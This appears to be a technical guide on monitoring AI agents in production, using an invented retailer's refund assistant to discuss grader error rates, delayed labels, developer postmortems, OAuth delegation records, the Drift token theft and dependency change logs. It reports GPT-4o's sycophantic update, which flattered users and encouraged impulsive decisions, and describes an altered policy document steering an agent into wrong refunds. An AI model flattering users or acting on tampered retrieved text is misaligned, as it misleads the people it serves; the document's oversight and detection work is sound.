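An agreement rate is a poor measure of how well a grader catches rare faults. If 1% of runs are faulty, a grader that passes everything agrees with a perfect human reviewer 99% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies agents that handle transactions for customers, points out that most research measures whether a grader ranks answers as people do, and seldom measures what the grader misses. It cites work from 2025 in which graders recognised fewer than 25% of the bad answers.

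*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, reports its grader's false passes and false fails separately. The grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with the annotators' consensus on 250 of 278 sampled decisions (89.9%). It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that annotators marked as failed and failed 16 of the 202 that they marked as passed. If these error rates held in production and 1% of runs had faults, the grader would flag nearly 9% of runs, and fewer than one in ten of the flagged runs would have a real fault. The rates may not hold, because the researchers selected the sample partly by the grader's verdicts. On safety criteria, annotators agreed with 81 of the grader's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails.

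A model grader's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to check. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) had three people label each of 200 coding-agent runs and compared three model graders with the majority label. The graders agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent read files it shouldn't have. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study by Mohammadi in which graders found only 45% of the defects in an agent's steps when its final answer was correct. For the refund assistant, these results suggest asking several narrow questions, such as "was the item opened?" and "does the policy allow refunds for opened items?", instead of one broad question about whether the assistant behaved properly.

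A grader's consistency is weak evidence of its accuracy, because a bias, such as favouring long answers, can affect its verdicts in the same way every time. The same review cites research in which graders repeated their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 while showing systematic bias.

A change to the system under observation can also change the grader's error rates. Suppose a model update makes the refund assistant's answers longer, and the grader's specificity falls from 97% to 95% because it mistakes some of the extra detail for invented conditions. The assistant is no worse, but flags rise from 3.87% to 5.85% of runs. The correction, still using the old specificity, gives an estimated fault rate of 3.3%, so the retailer would wrongly think that faults had more than tripled.

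In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured such differences by having two larger models grade two small models' answers to questions from a standard test. Fiedler summarises a grader's quality as *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction. A *J* of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The retailer's grader has a *J* of 0.87, while the values in Fiedler's case study ran from 0.09 to 0.67. On biology questions, one grader had a *J* of 0.18 for the first model's answers and 0.53 for the second's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the grader's error rates on only one of them, the comparison could favour the worse model with high confidence.

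Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the fault rate changes, provided the grader's error rates stay the same. They consider that a reasonable assumption where the grader and its prompt don't change, but Fiedler shows that the error rates can still differ between models. An operator watching a live system can't rely on the fault rate or the error rates to stay constant, so people need to label a fresh random sample regularly, and always after a change of model or prompt.

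*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes, through a mathematical argument, that error rates measured on one agent can't in general be applied to another. It proposes correcting scores only where human labels cover the runs in question, and otherwise reporting a range. It also recommends a confidence sequence, a kind of interval that stays valid however often someone looks at it, which suits a team that checks its results daily. When the paper appeared, nobody had run the procedure on real agents with live graders. The paper discloses that an AI model drafted or edited all of it, including the proofs, so the mathematics needs independent checking.

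Most dashboards show none of this uncertainty. A participant in the NIST workshops described recording it as "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". For a graded measure, the retailer could at least display an interval and the date when people last checked the grader.

### When the truth arrives late

Audits of the refund assistant take seven days, and card disputes can take up to 120 days to arrive. If the retailer plots disputes by conversation date, the last few months always look misleadingly better than earlier ones, because many of their disputes haven't arrived yet.

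The retailer can avoid this by comparing groups of conversations at the same age. Suppose each day's conversations eventually lead to 40 disputes, of which 10 arrive within 30 days. If the conversations of 1 September have led to 16 disputes by 1 October, the retailer should compare that number with the usual 10. Sixteen is about two standard deviations above 10, which is weak evidence of a change if it happens for one day but strong evidence if it continues for a week. This method gives an answer after 30 days instead of 120, although customers complaining sooner could also cause such a rise.

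The retailer should also record the date each label arrived. Otherwise, an analyst who tests a new alarm on old data will use audit results that nobody had at the time, and the alarm will look faster than it could have been.

To get an answer sooner, operators often estimate quality without any labels. Each method depends on an assumption that the operator can't check until labels arrive:

| Estimate | What it assumes |
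|---|---|
| Change in the inputs, such as new topics in customers' questions | Outcomes change only when inputs do |
| The model's own confidence | The model is right about as often as before at each level of confidence |
| Share of runs that a model grader flags | The grader's error rates haven't changed |
| Agreement between two models on the same case | The two models don't make the same mistakes |

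Most of these measures don't detect the altered policy document. Customers ask the same questions as before, so a measure of their questions doesn't change. The assistant follows a clear written rule, so its confidence would probably stay high. Two models that read the altered passage will agree with each other and both be wrong. A measure that included the hashes of retrieved passages would detect the new text, but it couldn't show whether the text was wrong.

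Label-free estimates help operators decide which runs to examine first, and a sudden change in one is worth investigating. Operators should check these estimates, like any other proxy, against the audit and stop using any that do not track its results.

### Declines in quality that developers' tests missed

Large AI developers have far more evaluation staff than a retailer, and their published accounts of failures show how these problems arise in practice. In August and September 2025, three faults reduced the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

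| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Occasional wrong characters, such as Thai words in an English answer, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug, exposed by a code change | Late August | The system sometimes discarded the most probable next word | 4 and 12 September |

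The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, close to the 1% of conversations that the altered policy reaches in the refund example. Even if the misrouted answers had been half as good as normal, average quality would have fallen by only 0.4%. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among servers unintentionally sent more of them to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

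The effect also varied between users, because a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. Some people had a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests. A test that divided results by server type would have isolated the affected requests, much as dividing by passage isolates the 200 conversations.

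Anthropic ordinarily checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks by engineers, and releases them to a small group first. The evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that scores only the final result could miss such mistakes, which a user would see. Anthropic acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

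The compiler bug was hard to diagnose even after it was discovered, because its effect depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether engineers had debugging tools on. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where the routing error would have been visible.

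OpenAI's failure in April 2025 was different, because the test results were favourable and the company acted on them. On 25 April, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

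OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well on offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions before release, including evaluations of behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the favourable results despite the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

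Adding more users to the A/B test wouldn't have fixed its reliance on user approval, which it measured through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs ratings, which it believes probably amplified the sycophancy. The test therefore checked whether the model pleased users after training had rewarded it for doing so. The retailer would make the same mistake if it judged its assistant by customer satisfaction, because customers who receive refunds they aren't owed will be pleased.

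OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday, after two days of monitoring early use and user feedback. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began rolling back fully to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said that behavioural problems can block a release even when A/B results look good, and that it would add evaluations for sycophancy. Those evaluations would catch the same fault if it recurred, but catching a different undesirable trait would still depend on someone noticing it and being taken seriously.

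Anthropic had another decline in quality in 2026, this time from changes to the software around its models. Its April report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces users' complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it respond faster. On 26 March, it introduced a feature to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every turn afterwards, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced the quality of code.

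Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Complaints began in early March, but neither Anthropic's own use of the product nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic reversed the first change on 7 April, fixed the second on 10 April and removed the third on 20 April. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

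The three changes had passed different checks. In internal tests, the lower reasoning setting had given slightly worse results and much faster responses. Anthropic knew about the loss but misjudged how much users would mind. The memory bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. The instruction on length had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found its effect only by removing lines from the standing instructions one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

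A small drop in a model's pass rate is hard to detect. Suppose the rate falls from 80% to 77%. With 500 separate tasks for each version, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so random variation could easily produce or hide such a drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 2,800 tasks for each version. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces that number, because differences in difficulty then cancel out.

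These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't check the causes they give. The companies chose to publish them after public complaints, so the cases may exaggerate how often users notice a problem before the developer does. Even so, users supplied the decisive evidence each time, and in both of its cases Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish their reports from the normal level of complaint. Operators can do better by treating complaints as another measured outcome, with its own baseline and slices. For the retailer, 30 complaints spread over all 20,000 conversations may be ordinary, but ten complaints from the 200 conversations that share a new passage would justify an investigation the same day.

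## Recording who or what acted

The retailer tests by slice and finds 200 conversations that share a new passage, and the run records show what the assistant did in each. The trace of the headphones refund also identifies a customer and a service account, but neither changed the policy. To find out who did, an investigator needs identity records from several other systems.

### The principals behind one refund

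At least five principals contributed to the $40 payment for the headphones:

| Principal | Contribution | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer cust-20417 | Asked for the refund | Shop sign-in log; conversation |
| Agent refund-assistant, version 3.2.0 | Called the payment tool | Trace |
| Service account svc-refund-assistant | Supplied the credential that the payment tool accepted | Payment service's access log |
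| Employee or release program that deployed prompt 41 | Set the standing instructions | Deployment log |
| Account that last edited the returns policy | Wrote the text that the model followed | Policy wiki's edit history |

The agent and the service account need separate entries because several agents can share one account. If the retailer later adds an exchange assistant that also uses svc-refund-assistant, the account name alone won't identify which agent paid.

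*Bounded Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a principal with credentials and permissions but "no independent intent". The definition is a useful reminder to look for the people who instructed the agent, supplied its documents or gave it access. But investigators shouldn't assume from it that somebody wanted the result, since a model can depart from the intended outcome on its own.

Every entry in the table names an account or a program, which is weaker evidence of who acted than it seems. The wiki's history may show that a policy editor changed the passage when someone else did it with the editor's stolen password.

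### What each identity log holds

Five kinds of log record identities. Their exact contents vary between products, but the usual division is as follows:

| Log | What it usually holds | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Account, time, network address, device, success or failure | Everything the account did afterwards |
| Token issue | Who requested a token, for whom, for which service, with what permissions and expiry | Whether anyone used the token, and who else has a copy |
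| Cloud audit | Account, operation, resource, time, network address | The customer behind the operation; often, reads of stored data |
| Application | Customer, conversation, business action | Anything that bypassed the application |
| Administrative change | Who changed a setting or permission, with old and new values | The reason; edits made in systems that it doesn't cover |

In the refund case, the cloud audit log might contain 1,050 almost identical entries in which svc-refund-assistant calls the payment service. Only the application log connects each call to a customer. The sign-in log would show the customer's visit but probably nothing about the assistant, because a program with a valid token doesn't sign in again for each action.

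The edit to the returns policy could be missing from all five. Many organisations treat a wiki as a place for documents and collect records of administrative changes only from servers and cloud accounts. Editing the wiki affects this assistant in much the same way as editing its prompt, so the retailer should copy the wiki's edit history to the same protected store as its other logs.

Writing the token's identifier in both the token-issue log and the application log takes little effort and makes it much easier to match these logs to traces.

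### Delegation by token exchange

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service without sharing the user's password. The program presents a token, which the service accepts as proof of permission. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which contain named statements called claims.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a user. With impersonation, the program receives a token that identifies only the user, so a service can't tell the program from the user. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the program and the user.

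For the refund assistant, delegation would work like this:

1. The customer signs in. The authorization server, which issues tokens, gives the assistant's application a subject token that identifies the customer.
2. The application obtains an actor token that identifies the assistant.
3. When the model asks for a refund, the application sends both tokens to the authorization server and requests a new one that works only at the payment service and only for refunds.
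4. The server validates both tokens and checks whether this assistant may act for this customer. The subject token can include a "may_act" claim that identifies the permitted actor.
5. The server issues a token containing both identities. The payment service checks it, pays the refund and logs both.

The model itself never needs to see a token. The new token for the headphones refund might contain:

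```
{
  "iss":       "shop-login",
  "aud":       "payment-service",
  "exp":       "14:03:10",
  "jti":       "tok-6604",
  "scope":     "refund:create",
  "client_id": "svc-refund-assistant",
  "sub":       "cust-20417",
  "act":       { "sub": "refund-assistant" }
}
```

The "sub" claim identifies the subject, here the customer, and "act" identifies the actor. The "iss" claim identifies the issuer, "aud" identifies the service that should accept the token, and "jti" identifies the token itself. The token expires a minute after issue. (A real token gives the expiry as a number of seconds since 1970.) The "client_id" claim adds the service account that requested the exchange, so the token identifies three of the five principals, but not who deployed the prompt or who edited the policy.

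Token exchange doesn't guarantee delegation, because the actor token is optional. If the application sends only the customer's token, the result is impersonation, and the payment service's log will look as if the customer had issued the refund. The retailer can check for this by looking for an "act" claim in a sample of issued tokens.

The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Jones and colleagues note that cancelling the old token doesn't generally cancel the new one, unless a particular product adds that feature. Short expiry times limit the damage this can do. The token-issue log should record the identifiers of both tokens, since it may be the only place where investigators can connect them.

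### How to write a chain of two agents

Suppose the retailer adds a general shopping assistant, which passes refund requests to the refund assistant. The token that reaches the payment service would then contain a nested claim:

```
{
  "aud":   "payment-service",
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "sub":   "cust-20417",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-assistant",
    "act": { "sub": "shopping-assistant" }
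  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. This token therefore records that the customer asked the shopping assistant, which asked the refund assistant, which is now calling the payment service.

The standard treats earlier actors as "informational only", so the payment service must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow the refund. The shopping assistant's name can help an investigator afterwards, but under the standard the payment service can't refuse a refund because that assistant was involved.

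*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) applies the method to a gateway between a company's agents and its tools. Each agent in the chain adds one level of nesting. According to the paper, the most common misconfiguration is setting the authorization server to expect the user's original token to be addressed to the gateway, when it is addressed to the agent's application.

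The paper describes the result as a complete delegation trail. That is plausible when one authorization server handles every exchange under one set of rules, but less certain with several servers. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and validating them from one exchange to the next. A server could therefore drop the shopping assistant's name and still issue a token with a valid signature.

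A complete trail wouldn't necessarily prevent harm either. *Bounded Agents* argues that recording a chain of delegation doesn't in itself reduce the authority passed along it. An agent can request a token with fewer permissions than the one it received, but the standard doesn't make it do so at each step. A token that permits both reading documents and sending email also doesn't express a rule against combining the two to send confidential data outside. In Microsoft's email scenario, the documents would still have gone out even if a perfect token had recorded which agent sent them and for which user.

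### Shared keys and short-lived identities

Many programs use an API key instead, a long secret string that a service accepts from anyone who has it. If the refund assistant, a nightly correction script and a tool for human staff all use the same key, the payment service can't record which of them paid a particular refund. The network address sometimes helps, but programs behind the same gateway often share one. The choice of credential determines how much the payment service can log:

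| Credential | Principals in the payment service's log |
|---|---|
| Shared API key | None of the five, only "payments-key" |
| Customer's token, reused by the assistant | cust-20417 |
| Service account's token | svc-refund-assistant |
| Token from an exchange with both identities | cust-20417, refund-assistant and svc-refund-assistant |

*AI Identity* (2026) argues that reusing a user's token and giving agents broad, permanent API keys both destroy the accountability that made OAuth valuable. A shared key also makes it harder to respond to an incident. To cut off one misbehaving program, the retailer would have to replace the key everywhere, and refunds would stop until it finished.

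A workload is a running program, and a workload identity is a credential for that program alone. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST concept paper, lists SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to give agents such identities. SPIFFE is a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to workloads, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Before issuing a credential, SPIRE checks evidence about the program, such as which machine and container it runs in, through a process called attestation.

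These credentials commonly last an hour or less, and the software renews them automatically. Someone who copies one from a log or a backup will probably find that it has expired, but an intruder who controls the running program can still obtain new ones.

Investigators may arrive a week after a short-lived credential has expired, so the retailer should log each credential issued, with the program version and machine that received it. Each entry also needs a stable name, such as "refund-assistant", alongside the temporary identifier, or every restart will look like a new principal. Attestation normally covers only the program and the environment it runs in, so the workload identity would stay the same if someone changed a prompt or policy document that the program loads while running.

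### Agent identity standards in 2026

Most of the parts for recording an agent's identity already exist, but there is no agreed way to combine them. Booth and colleagues propose a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to show how existing standards apply to agents. They are considering OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, as well as standards for creating and cancelling accounts across systems and for writing access rules.

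The paper asks readers how to link an agent's actions to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny them, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task. It also asks how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. The proposed project would begin with agents inside organisations and exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

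Public comment ran from 5 February to 2 April 2026. Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session scheduled for 10 November, reports over 600 formal responses. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. It uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper has "AI". NIST has yet to publish a draft description of the project, so operators can't expect a finished practice guide soon.

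*AI Identity* reports that NIST's project and industry guidance both treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a gap that blocks adoption by large organisations. The project's concept paper raises the question of how to handle delegation but doesn't call this gap an obstacle to adoption.

Two proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards, address parts of this gap. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors in different kinds of token and to classify them by type. A service could then distinguish a person from an agent without guessing from the name. Prasad and colleagues propose six ways to preserve a chain of actors, which differ in how much of the chain each recipient sees and how the recipient can verify it.

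Both are drafts that their authors submitted, and neither is an agreed standard. An April version of the actor-chain proposal (IETF, 2026) carries the usual warning to cite it only as "work in progress". McGuinness's draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless renewed, and the June version of the actor-chain proposal on 17 December.

Tools need identities too, since an attacker could offer a harmful tool under a familiar name. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes ETDI, a proposal in which a tool's provider signs a versioned definition that includes the permissions the tool requires. For now, an operator can reasonably use RFC 8693 for delegation, add its own field for the type of actor, and expect to rename that field later.

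### Signals that give a change meaning

An identity signal is an unusual event in the records of who did what. It can change how an operator interprets a change in behaviour. Suppose the refund rate in conversations with the new passage rises from 5% to 30%. If the policy manager approved the passage as part of a planned extension of refund rights, the rise may be what the retailer wanted. If an account that had never edited the wiki changed the passage at night without review, the rise suggests an attack.

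Each signal can also have an innocent explanation:

| Signal | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first-seen principal edits the policy | An intruder created or took over an account | A new employee has started work | Staff records |
| The assistant's account gains permission to edit the document index | Someone is preparing to alter documents | An engineer is adding a feature or fixing an outage | The approved request |
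| Someone uses a token from a new place | A thief has a copy | The cloud provider moved the program, or an employee is travelling | The supplier's list of addresses |
| Someone edits a prompt outside the release process | A person is avoiding review | Staff are correcting a harmful error urgently | A call to the person whose account made the edit |

The staff member should make that call to a known number, because an intruder who controls the account could answer a message sent to it.

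Signals with harmless causes are common enough to mislead an investigator. Suppose each of the four signals occurs for harmless reasons on 5% of days, independently of the others. At least one will then occur on about 19% of days (1 − 0.95⁴). An investigator who checks the day before an unrelated drop in quality will therefore find a suspicious-looking identity event almost one time in five. A signal is much stronger evidence if it involves something the affected runs used, such as the altered passage, and if runs before the event were normal.

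Whether an actor counts as "first-seen" also depends on how far back the records go. A finance employee who corrects the policy once a year will look new in a 90-day log.

### The change to Grok's prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it repeatedly brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3.15 am on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that the change violated its policies and values, and that it had investigated thoroughly.

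xAI acknowledged that the person had circumvented its existing code review for prompts. It announced three controls:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review every change.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, as Cheddar reports.
- It would set up a team, on duty at all hours, to respond to incidents that its automated systems missed.

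Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that xAI didn't disclose who made the change. xAI's statement also omits how the person got around the review and which records the investigation used. The time of the change is slightly uncertain because xAI gave it in Pacific Standard Time when California was on daylight time. Operators can avoid this ambiguity by recording times in UTC.

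Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* also reports an earlier incident of this kind. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for pushing an unapproved change to the prompt. If both accounts are accurate, any steps the company took after February failed to prevent unreviewed changes.

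Required review is the most direct of the announced controls, provided that no employee can change the live prompt another way. Publishing prompts lets outsiders notice a strange instruction, but only if the published text is the text in use. An operator can test this by hashing the prompt the application sends and comparing the result with the hashes of approved versions. The comparison would flag an unreviewed prompt the first time it ran, whoever had written it. The operator would still need the administrative-change log to identify who made the change, and that log would need to be protected from employees who can edit prompts.

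### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies place on their websites. In 2025 it belonged to Salesloft, a sales software company. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, and that August an intruder used stolen tokens to copy data. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

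Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the security firm Mandiant's findings. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. A new guest user is a first-seen principal, so at least one identity signal existed more than a month before the thefts. Companies also add guests for ordinary reasons, such as hiring a contractor.

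The security company Cloudflare (2025) was a Drift customer and published a detailed timeline from its Salesforce logs:

| Time (UTC) | Activity |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Login with the Drift integration's credential from an address on Amazon's cloud, then a request for a list of all data types |
| 13 August, 19:33 | A broad query of customer support cases |
| 14 August | Counts of accounts, contacts and users; a check of the limits on requests |
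| 16 August, 19:28 | A count of support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 | Login from an address at another hosting company, then an export of the text of support cases in just over three minutes |
| 17 August, 11:15 | Deletion of the export job |

Every request used a valid credential, so the log showed the expected name. The unusual features were the network address, the name of the software making the requests, the queries and the size of the export. Clari/Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic should come only from a published list of addresses, and that they should treat any other successful connection as suspect. An alert based on that list could have reached Cloudflare about four and a half days before the export. Instead, Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare of the theft on 23 August.

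A looser rule, such as an alert for logins from an unfamiliar hosting company, could have missed the intruder until the final day because Drift itself ran on Amazon's cloud. An exact list produces false alarms whenever the supplier adds a server without updating the list, but a quick call to the supplier can resolve them.

Deleting the export job removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare's team reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), also found that the deletions had left the logs intact. It advised customers to examine the activity of the Drift connection's user, the connection's authentication records and the query log. It also suggested asking Salesforce for the intruder's exact queries, probably because some customers couldn't see these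 in their own logs.

Drift's conversation logs would have been little help to a customer, because the intruder used the tokens directly and had no need to talk to the chatbot. The evidence was in the logs of the service that held the data, but those identified only a credential and some addresses, not a person. Google and Cloudflare use different labels for the intruder.

The stolen text contained further credentials. Cloudflare searched its own copy, found 104 of its API tokens in the support cases, and replaced them immediately as a precaution. It has found no suspicious activity linked to them.

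The first public accounts also left out some of the connections at risk. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic, a software company, received no notification but investigated because it used Drift. It found that its Salesforce data was unaffected but that the Drift Email connection had exposed one email account. A company could check for this only if it knew that it used Drift and which of its systems Drift could reach.

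## Recording what the system depends on and when it changed

The operator of an AI system should keep track of every dependency, not only suppliers like Drift. A dependency is anything outside the application's own code that shapes its behaviour. Most dependencies can change even when the operator's engineers release nothing.

### What can change without a code release

An inventory lists each dependency with a version mark, a name or value that should change whenever the dependency does.

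| Dependency | Version mark | Source of the change record | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Dated snapshot name, as returned with each answer | Provider's release notes; the operator's run records | Model provider |
| Model weights that the operator runs | Hash of each file; publisher's signature | Download and deployment logs | Publisher; operator chooses when to update |
| System prompt | Version number and hash of the text | Release process | Operator |
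| Guardrail settings | Hash of the settings; version of any filtering model | Administrative change log; supplier's notes | Operator and supplier |
| Document index | Snapshot name; hash of each passage; version of the search model | Index build log; edit history of each source | Authors of the documents; team that builds the index |
| Tool descriptions and servers | Hash of each description as received; server version | Comparison at each connection | Supplier of the tool |
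| Packages | Version and hash of each file | Lock file; deployment log | Maintainers; operator chooses when to update |
| Routing and hardware | Hash of the gateway's settings; region | Gateway's change log; provider's notices | Operator for its gateway, provider for the rest |

Guardrails are filters that check what enters and leaves a model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) treats each filter as a separate component with its own dependencies and updates. An attacker who controlled a filter could switch it off for chosen users while it worked normally for everyone else.

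A document index also has several parts. An embedding model turns text into lists of numbers, a database stores them, a search program finds the passages closest to a question, and another program arranges those passages for the language model. An update to the embedding model could change which passages the refund assistant receives, even if nobody has edited a document.

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook. A tool server sends the model a description of each tool, which the model uses to decide when to call that tool. The supplier can rewrite these descriptions at any time, which has much the same effect as rewriting part of the prompt.

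Names are as unreliable for identifying versions of code as they are for policy documents. Many developers automatically run Trivy, a security scanner, when they build software. Trend Micro (2026) reports that on 19 March attackers used stolen credentials to move 76 of the 77 version tags of one Trivy component to malicious code. Developers who had selected a version by its tag received the malicious code under the old name, which they would have avoided by specifying the code's hash instead.

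### The inventory and the runtime record

A bill of materials is an inventory in a standard format that programs can read. The CycloneDX format, from OWASP, has included a Machine Learning Bill of Materials since 2023, with entries for models and datasets. The SPDX format, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. Either can hold the name, supplier and version of a hosted model, but the operator can't add a hash of the weights because it doesn't have the file. The operator also has to add its own prompts, guardrail settings and index snapshots, because a tool that scans only packages will miss them.

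Runtime activity is what the system did: which packages it loaded, which hosts it contacted and which documents it fetched. It can differ from the inventory even when the inventory is accurate. LiteLLM, an open-source package that applications use to call models from many providers, reads a list of model prices that its maintainers keep online. In January 2026, someone added a malformed entry to that list (LiteLLM, 2026). Installed copies silently fell back to an older list, and some users lost cost tracking for newer models. The package version in their inventories hadn't changed, but a record of fetched files would have contained the failed read.

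The inventory is still necessary because it covers components that a given run didn't use and machines that no longer exist. It also lets an operator use software to check for known bad versions listed in advisories from security databases. One such advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), lists malicious versions of LiteLLM. Without an inventory, the operator has to search every machine while the attacker may still be using whatever they stole.

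The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests using runtime activity for what it calls API profiling. Engineers record the calls that the software around a model makes during development, and later raise an alarm if it makes unusual ones, such as an unexpected network connection. This should work well against malicious packages, but it would not detect the altered refund policy, because the assistant makes the same calls to pay a wrong refund as a correct one.

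### The refund assistant's change log

A change record is a timestamped entry that gives what changed, from which version to which, and by which principal. This is the retailer's invented log for the day the policy document was altered:

| Time (UTC) | Dependency | From | To | Principal | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:52 | Returns policy in the wiki | passage 4c9d...a3 | passage b81e...07 | wiki-user-318 | None |
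| 02:00 | Document index | index-211 | index-212 | svc-index-builder | Scheduled nightly job |
| 09:30 | System prompt | refund-prompt-40 | refund-prompt-41 | svc-release | Request 1184 |
| 11:15 | Package that reads orders | orders-client 5.1.2 | orders-client 5.1.3 | svc-release | Request 1187 |

A log that covered only the release process would contain only the last two rows, and an engineer would probably spend the day examining a harmless prompt and package. If the retailer also logged index builds but not wiki edits, the altered passage would appear to come from the nightly job.

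The edit was made at 00:52 but could not affect a customer until the index build at 02:00. The log should therefore record both when someone made each change and when it took effect. For a gradual release, it should also record the share of runs that received the new version at each stage.

Some changes will bypass every process that writes to the log. An hourly hash check, like the one that would flag an unreviewed prompt, can find them if it also covers the live settings and tool descriptions. If a hash changes and the log has no matching entry, somebody should explain the change. The retailer can also give each complete set of versions an identifier and store it with every run, so that analysts can compare runs before and after a change without having to match timestamps.

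Change records are useful for ordinary faults too. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM broke the reuse of stored prompts for people running Anthropic's Claude Code through Amazon's cloud. For the customers who reported it, the share of requests that could reuse a stored prompt fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending rose two- to threefold. Every request still returned status 200 and a correct answer. A customer who compared the date of the rise with a change log would have seen the upgrade as a likely cause.

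### Noticing a provider's unannounced change

The retailer should request a dated snapshot of its model, such as "model-a-2026-08-14", instead of the general name. If the provider keeps its promise not to change the snapshot, the model stays the same, but the software and hardware that run it can still change. In 2025, for example, a routing fault at Anthropic affected answers from a model whose name stayed the same. Providers also retire old snapshots, and the operator then has to move to another one and test it.

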